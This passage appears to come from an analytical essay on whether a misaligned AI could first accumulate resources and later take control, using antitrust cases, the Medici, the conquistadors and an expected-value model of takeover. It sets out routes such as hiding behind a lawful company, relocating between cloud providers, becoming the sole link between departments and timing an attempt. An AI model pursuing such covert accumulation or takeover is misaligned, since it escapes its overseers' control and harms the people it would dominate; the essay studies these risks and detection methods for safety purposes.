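Investors who want to influence a company face a similar rule. American law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a public company's shares to disclose it. For decades the buyer had ten days to do so and could keep buying in the meantime. When some critics asked regulators to shorten this window, Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2013), in *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors*, studied about 2,000 disclosures by activist hedge funds between 1994 and 2007 and found that several of the critics' factual claims didn't match the evidence. The regulator nonetheless cut the window to five business days in 2023.

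Zeng reports in *Do Managers Exploit Private Information about Their Firm's Investor Base?* that the share price typically jumps by about 6% when an investor discloses such a stake. Buyers keep quiet to profit from this jump. An investor who secretly bought 5% of a company worth $1 billion gains about $3 million. If the law required disclosure at 1%, the gain on the hidden shares would be about $600,000. A lower threshold makes secrecy less profitable, but it also gives investors less reason to challenge bad managers.

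*Trading Ahead of Barbarians’ Arrival at the Gate* (2024) shows that a company's managers are better than other traders at detecting when someone is buying up its shares before the purchases are disclosed. The managers respond by keeping their shares or buying more, which lets them profit when the price rises and helps them keep control. If an AI is accumulating resources, the people closest to it may likewise be the first to notice, but they may decide to profit from what they know instead of telling anyone.

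### From conduct to remedy in four cases

Standard Oil, Microsoft, Google and Meta are the best-known American examples of suits against firms that were already large.

| Firm | Conduct at issue | Suit | Ruling | Remedy | Years from conduct to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Buying up rival refineries, from 1872 | 1906 | Against Standard Oil in 1909 and, at the Supreme Court, in 1911 | Break-up into 34 companies, 1911 | 39 |
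| Microsoft | Campaign against Netscape's web browser, from 1995 | 1998 | Against Microsoft in 2000 and, in part, on appeal in 2001 | Limits on its contracts and conduct, 2002 | 7 |
| Google Search | Paying to be the default search engine, from 2005 | 2020 | Against Google, 2024 | Data-sharing and limits on contracts, 2025, now under appeal | 20 |
| Meta | Buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 | 2020 | For Meta, 2025 | None, with the FTC's appeal pending | 14 so far |

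The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The United States had no federal competition law until 1890, and counting from then cuts Standard Oil's 39 years to 21. A small firm may lawfully pay to be the default search engine, so Google's early deals could have become a legal problem only as it came to dominate search. It handled about 80% of American searches by 2009, and counting from then gives 16 years.

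In the three cases with a remedy, the government took 34 years to sue Standard Oil, 15 to sue Google and 3 to sue Microsoft. The court stage was shorter for Standard Oil and Google, at five years each, but slightly longer for Microsoft, at four. The conduct was still legal for part of the time before the suits, but much of the delay came from noticing the problem, gathering evidence and deciding to act.

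Standard Oil had also survived an earlier loss in court. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust through which Standard Oil's owners ran the business, but the same owners kept control and regrouped under a New Jersey company in 1899. An AI expelled by one cloud provider might similarly move to another in a different country.

After the federal break-up of Standard Oil, the same shareholders owned the 34 successor companies in the same proportions. Two of these, which became Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999. A trial judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000, but the appeal court overturned that order, and the firm kept Windows and its browser. By the time the 2002 settlement took effect, Netscape had lost most of its users and a larger company had bought it. The Microsoft case may still have made the firm more cautious towards later rivals, but that effect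 is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally blocked competition by paying billions of dollars a year to firms such as Apple, and he ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*, which relays Reuters, reports that these may include AI companies such as OpenAI. But he let Google keep its Chrome browser and Android phone system and continue paying for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' complaint that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". This illustrates the accumulate-first strategy, because Google can still use the money after the conduct that earned it has ended.

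Meta has kept Instagram and WhatsApp, and the delay in challenging the purchases has helped its defence. Koenig (2026), in *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*, reports Meta's argument that it has no monopoly because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. That argument depends on the current market rather than the market when Meta bought Instagram. The FTC appealed in January 2026, and Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, reports that the appeal court will hear the Google and Meta cases in January 2027.

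### How quickly authorities act on one large deal

Authorities usually deal with single large mergers in months. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) lists several from that year. In August the FTC won a court order that stopped Henkel, which makes Loctite construction adhesive, from buying its main competitor, Liquid Nails. The building materials company CRH had to sell two asphalt plants to complete a $133.9 million purchase, which is close to the minimum size for a reportable deal. In July twelve states sued over Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. They settled in September, and the deal closed on 6 October.

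Competition law does treat acquisitions differently from gradual growth, but size alone doesn't explain the difference. Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion, well above the threshold for reporting a merger, and the FTC reviewed the deal in 2012 and let it through. At the time, Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue. Reviewers can judge a purchase only by how it looks at the time, so a firm that buys early can gain a great deal before the danger is obvious. An AI could gain in the same way by openly asking for a permission that looked minor, even if its employer was careful.

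### What an AI would have that a firm lacks, and the reverse

A firm can keep trading while it defends itself because it has legal rights to own property, demand a hearing and appeal. An AI acting without permission has none of these rights. A bank can freeze a suspicious account under its own rules, and in Britain a magistrates' court can freeze one on reasonable suspicion that the money comes from crime, before prosecutors have charged anybody. A cloud provider can stop serving a customer who breaks its terms. Undoing the AI's gains therefore need not take 17 years, provided people know what it has.

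That removes most of the four or five years between suit and remedy. It does much less to shorten the years before the suit, when somebody has to notice the problem and decide it is worth acting on. In the cases of AI agents taking things without permission, this stage took between a day and three months, but those agents did little to hide, and the companies that found them already controlled the computers they ran on.

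A firm is also much easier to find than a hidden AI because it has an address, directors and published accounts. American accounting rules require public companies to report how much cash they spent on acquisitions each year, and Wollmann used these totals to estimate undisclosed prices. If a company spent $60 million on two purchases and announced that one cost $25 million, the other must have cost $35 million. An unauthorised AI publishes no accounts, but the companies whose resources it uses keep their own. Subtracting the computing power used by authorised jobs from the total can reveal unauthorised use, much as a billing page exposed the coding agent that had bought its own model use.

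An AI could get many of a firm's protections by working through a lawful company. People would have to register the company and sign on its behalf, though they might not know whose plans they were carrying out. The company could own money and data centres, sue a supplier that cut it off unfairly, and grow for years without giving competition authorities any reason to act. If the authorities did sue, the company could keep most of its business while it appealed, as Google has.

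Those protections depend on the company behaving lawfully, or at least appearing to. If investigators found that it had started with stolen money, ordinary fraud law would apply, and a court could freeze its assets at the start of the case. Growing honestly avoids that danger but takes longer. A company that began with $1 million and grew by 20% a year would need about 25 years to reach $100 million, and few AI systems stay in service for even a tenth of that time. The AI would need much faster growth, successors that shared its goals, or control of the computers it ran on.

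An AI inside a large developer wouldn't need to set up its own company. If the developer denied that its system was dangerous, a government that wanted to switch the system off would face a firm with lawyers, paying customers and a right to appeal. The AI could benefit from that resistance without doing anything to cause it.

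## Turning accumulated resources into control

Standard Oil and Google kept much of what they had gained, but neither tried to govern. An AI following the accumulate-first strategy would eventually have to do something like governing a country, because premise 5 is that it can turn its resources into control that people can't reverse. Delaying the choice of a plan doesn't remove this conversion problem, since at some point the AI has to use its resources against people who resist.

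The AI in Bostrom's scenario plans its route to control first. An AI that gathers resources before planning still has to choose a route, and its resources may not suit the one it chooses. It also needs helpers who will act together when its opponents are weak. It has to hide its intentions until then, and it can no longer hide them once the attempt begins.

Supporters can reply that a large enough lead in resources makes up for a mediocre plan. Suppose the final plan has five steps and each works 70% of the time, so the whole plan works 17% of the time. If the AI has the resources to try each step twice, its chance rises to 62%, and with three tries to 87%. But if people shut it down after the first failure, its chance stays at 17% no matter how many resources it has. Resources can replace good planning only on steps where the AI can fail and try again.

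### Cosimo de' Medici's uncommitted moves

Florence in the early fifteenth century was a republic run by a few hundred families. Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, gained control of it in 1434 and founded a dynasty that dominated the city for three centuries. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, argue that he did not intend to take over the state until the very end of his rise.

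Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo de' Medici's style "robust action". Cosimo hardly ever made a public speech and held Florence's highest office for only three two-month terms. When people begged him to act, he typically promised to look into it. Others could read each of his moves in several ways. A loan to a neighbour might be business, friendship or politics. Padgett and Ansell think the point of this ambiguity was to keep his options open while rivals tried to narrow them. They took the idea from research on chess, where experts often try to keep several lines of play open and force the opponent to commit first.

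Cosimo's opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, did commit. Taxes for the wars between 1424 and 1433 were so high that they were destroying family fortunes. The oligarchs tried to shift the burden onto "new men", families that had only recently gained the right to hold office, and abolished the religious societies in which these families had organised. New men who lived near the Medici turned to them for help. Cosimo also lent heavily to the city at good interest rates, so he may have made money while appearing to rescue it.

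Padgett and Ansell found that the two sides had similar wealth. Among 215 politically active families, the median fortune was 20,874 florins for the Medici's supporters and 21,053 for the oligarchs. They also mapped nine kinds of relationship, including marriage, trade and personal loans, among the 92 families for which a historian had recorded at least one marriage or business tie. One cluster of families could reach the rest of the elite only through the Medici, and 93% of them actively joined the Medici party. Of the other families, 59% joined the oligarchs.

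The Medici party was shaped like a wheel. Its members had ties to the Medici at the hub but very few to one another. The Medici married into old families in other parts of the city and did business with new men close to home. These two groups despised each other, so they were unlikely to combine against the Medici. The oligarchs had married one another so often that many of them had an equal claim to lead.

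This mattered when the two sides confronted each other. The oligarchs had sent Cosimo into exile in 1433. A year later, Florence's regular drawing of lots produced a governing council friendly to him, and the oligarchs' leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his supporters to gather their troops in a square and seize the city hall. Only some came, and while he tried to summon more, some of those who had come left. The Medici's supporters quickly joined the council inside the building, although Cosimo was in Venice and could only send orders secretly. Albizzi's side gave up without a battle. The city recalled Cosimo and exiled his enemies.

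Cosimo's rise supports the accumulate-first argument in that he gained a state without having planned to. But his money doesn't explain his success, because the oligarchs had banished the Alberti family even though they were the pope's main bankers before the Medici. Cosimo also had a group of families that depended on him alone, which he couldn't have bought at the last minute. His enemies had helped create this group by refusing to marry into families that sympathised with a workers' revolt in 1378, which forced the Medici to look for marriages outside their own neighbourhood.

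An AI assistant also answers requests from people who seldom compare notes. If it became the only link between a company's departments, its position would be rather like Cosimo de' Medici's in Florence. But its developer could read every department's messages, whereas nobody in Florence, including Cosimo, could see the whole network.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The 92 families include too many active partisans and too few neutrals. The historian whose lists Padgett and Ansell used also identified oligarchs partly by whom the Medici exiled after winning, so who counted as an opponent depended partly on the outcome.

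### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looked for cases in which a small force conquered a large territory quickly.

| Conqueror | Force at the start | Aim | How he gained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men | The Aztec empire | Took the emperor hostage, then led a revolt of the empire's subjects and neighbours |
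| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire | Captured the emperor during a civil war, then allied with Inca generals and ruled through puppets |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Ports that controlled trade | Used better ships and local allies to take ports and hold them |

Kokotajlo, who says he isn't a historian, thinks better technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, having learned from earlier conquests. An AI might therefore need only a moderate advantage over its opponents. He suggests imagining a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up in charge, rather than a war between humans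 and robots.

Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, and he improvised a great deal. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 he lost many men escaping from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city that became his ally. A year later he attacked the capital again with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. He recovered from the defeat in 1520 because other people were willing to supply a second army.

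These cases support starting with a rough plan more than accumulating resources first. Each conqueror knew from the start what he wanted to take and worked out the details on the way. Cortés also gained most of his strength during the war, by openly offering allies a chance to overthrow a ruler they resented. Cosimo had the resources before he had the aim, but he never had to conquer a foreign state. None of the four quietly built up a general stockpile and later used it to subdue a hostile population.

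Timing helped at least two of them. Smallpox spread through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. After critics pointed out the role of disease, Kokotajlo added that such conquests may need a period of chaos, but he withdrew that suggestion after reading three histories. Afonso had no plague or civil war in his favor, though he was taking ports rather than whole empires.

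### Failed attempts and higher stakes

Historians write more about people who took power than about people who tried and failed. Suppose 5 of every 100 attempts succeed, and the records include every success but only a tenth of the failures. A reader of those records would conclude that about 34% of attempts succeed.

Kokotajlo answers that he didn't pick his cases selectively. Three conquerors came from the same small region in the same period, and dozens of less successful ones followed. He adds that the Americas had no other empires of that size for Spaniards to fail against. But some expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later took about 300 men inland in Florida, and four survived. Afonso failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

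The problem is worse for people who accumulate quietly, because somebody who gathers money and friends but never finds the right moment to seize power looks like any other rich person. Nobody knows how many Florentine bankers would have taken the state if they had been in Cosimo de' Medici's position.

The stakes would also be different. A Florentine family that backed the losing side risked exile or ruinous taxes, but most families could expect to live much as before under the Medici. A takeover by a misaligned AI could harm its helpers as much as its opponents, so people who understood the danger should resist harder and be harder to recruit. But they may not understand it. Cortés's allies thought they were getting rid of an overlord, and the Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled them too. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's capture of an emperor, while the Inca emperor fell for the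 same trap. People today can share warnings much faster, if those who discover a threat decide to report it.

### When an AI would gain by trying

Having the means to take over doesn't give an AI a reason to do it. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks when an attempt would be rational by the AI's own standards. The AI must have long-term goals, be able to make plans and carry them out, and think of takeover as an option. After that, the choice depends on five factors: how much it values its best alternative (S), how much it values the world after a successful takeover (A), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (I), its chance of success (p), and how it rates a failed attempt (F). A simple way to combine them is that the AI should try when

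p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting $10 million, but would then have to live on the run. Suppose she rates her present life at 60, getting the money at 100 and getting caught at 0, then lowers the 100 to 80 because she dislikes lying and stealing. The theft is worth 40 to her on average, which is less than 60, so she should keep her job. The theft would be the better choice only if her chance of success were above 75%.

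Gathering resources raises an AI's chance of taking over, but it may also improve the AI's present position. Suppose an AI rates takeover at 100 and failure at 0, and has no objection to the methods. Early on, it has a 5% chance of success, which gives an attempt an expected value of 5. It rates its present position at 10, so it should wait. Later it has a 50% chance, but its money and permissions now serve its goals so well that it rates its position at 60. It should still wait, and it might never find a good time to try. An AI with a goal that only total control could satisfy might rate the same position at 20, and then it should try.

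Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for AI takeover avoids these complications by assuming that takeover would be very easy and could happen in many ways. The AI could then ignore the risk of failure and choose a method it didn't object to, so even a slight preference for control would be enough to motivate takeover. But suppose an AI wants only to make one paperclip and is already 99.9% sure that it has. Taking over the world to check can add at most 0.1 percentage points of certainty, so a 1% chance of destroying the paperclip in the attempt makes takeover a bad idea.

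The condition of the world after a takeover also affects how much the AI gains. Carlsmith gives the example of a ruler who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom but could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An AI that needed help from other AIs might also have to share the gains with them.

He accepts that an AI may begin by seeking only a little more freedom or a few more resources, as people often do. But he expects takeover scenarios to involve, at some point, AIs that aim at takeover directly. An AI that accumulates resources first can put off deciding whether to aim at takeover for as long as it can keep gaining resources without that aim.

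### The argument for lawful trade

A reader who commented on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* thought it missed the main reason to worry less about violent takeover. An AI could instead argue for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a vast number of paperclips. Fighting would be expensive, and people and other AIs would have reason to oppose it. A war might have both humans and AIs on each side. The reader also argued that people with different values rarely try to overthrow one another, so a difference in values can't by itself be a strong reason to seize power.

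Another participant replied that this objection was only about how easy takeover would be. The reader argued that even an easy takeover may not be worth the trouble if trade already provides nearly everything the AI wants. Suppose an AI lawfully owns 99.9% of the world's wealth. Seizing the rest would add 0.1 percentage points to its share, so even a 0.2% chance of losing everything would make the attempt a bad bet.

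One commenter expected a misaligned AI to see almost no value in any peaceful alternative, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and people couldn't reliably promise it a share of the future. It might then choose plans that looked harmless but gradually improved its position. This is consistent with the earlier calculations, since an AI that rates its lawful prospects near zero should accept poor odds of success.

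The other answer is that trade hasn't always been more profitable than conquest. By one rough estimate, roads, irrigation and similar investments raised the Roman Empire's output per person by perhaps a quarter over three centuries. Conquest increased the population Rome ruled from about 5 million to more than 60 million. Industrial war later became so destructive that conquerors ruined much of what they wanted to take. A participant in another online discussion suggested that conquest might become profitable again for AIs that could rebuild factories quickly and copy their best workers, because they would lose less in a war.

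The possibility of lawful trade also makes an accumulating AI harder to recognise. An AI that intends always to obey the law and one that is waiting for a better chance to take control would both earn money and win people's trust, so an observer might see no difference for years.

### Losing control without a seizure

The reader who defended lawful trade conceded that the argument didn't cover a peaceful handover, in which people voluntarily give AIs more and more control. Another participant gave an extreme example in which the AIs might never break a law. They could persuade politicians to permit heat pollution from robot factories on the ocean floor, and the factories could multiply until they boiled the seas.

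The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, where a sudden event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones. In accumulative risks, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption build up and make one another worse. Society becomes less able to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse, which can happen even if no AI wants it.

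*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of influence. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI fills more of these roles, that need weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to voters. Each change can also speed up the others, as when wealthy companies lobby for laws that let them replace more workers. People could become unable to reverse the process even if every AI did what its owner asked.

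One reply is that people can keep some influence without working. Pensioners live on savings and transfers, and people could own shares in the companies that AI makes rich. AIs that wanted secure property might support the laws that protect people's property too. This would work only while somebody enforced those laws, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would gradually lose the ability to make anyone enforce them.

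A gradual loss of control avoids the conversion problem because there is no final moment when general resources have to overcome resistance. But it isn't evidence for the accumulate-first strategy, which requires one agent, or several with a shared goal, to gather resources for later use. Thousands of unconnected systems could each hold only what their own jobs require. Investigators might find nothing hidden, and rivals would have no single power to unite against. Switching off any one system would change very little, since its owner would probably replace it.

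An AI that deliberately gathers resources could gain from people handing power to AIs. Carlsmith describes "global vulnerability conditions", in which people keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it or because efforts to restrict the AIs succeed. If people had already handed over most factories, weapons and government offices, such an AI would need far fewer resources of its own to take control. It could also benefit from the trust that companies had come to place in AI systems generally, without having earned it.
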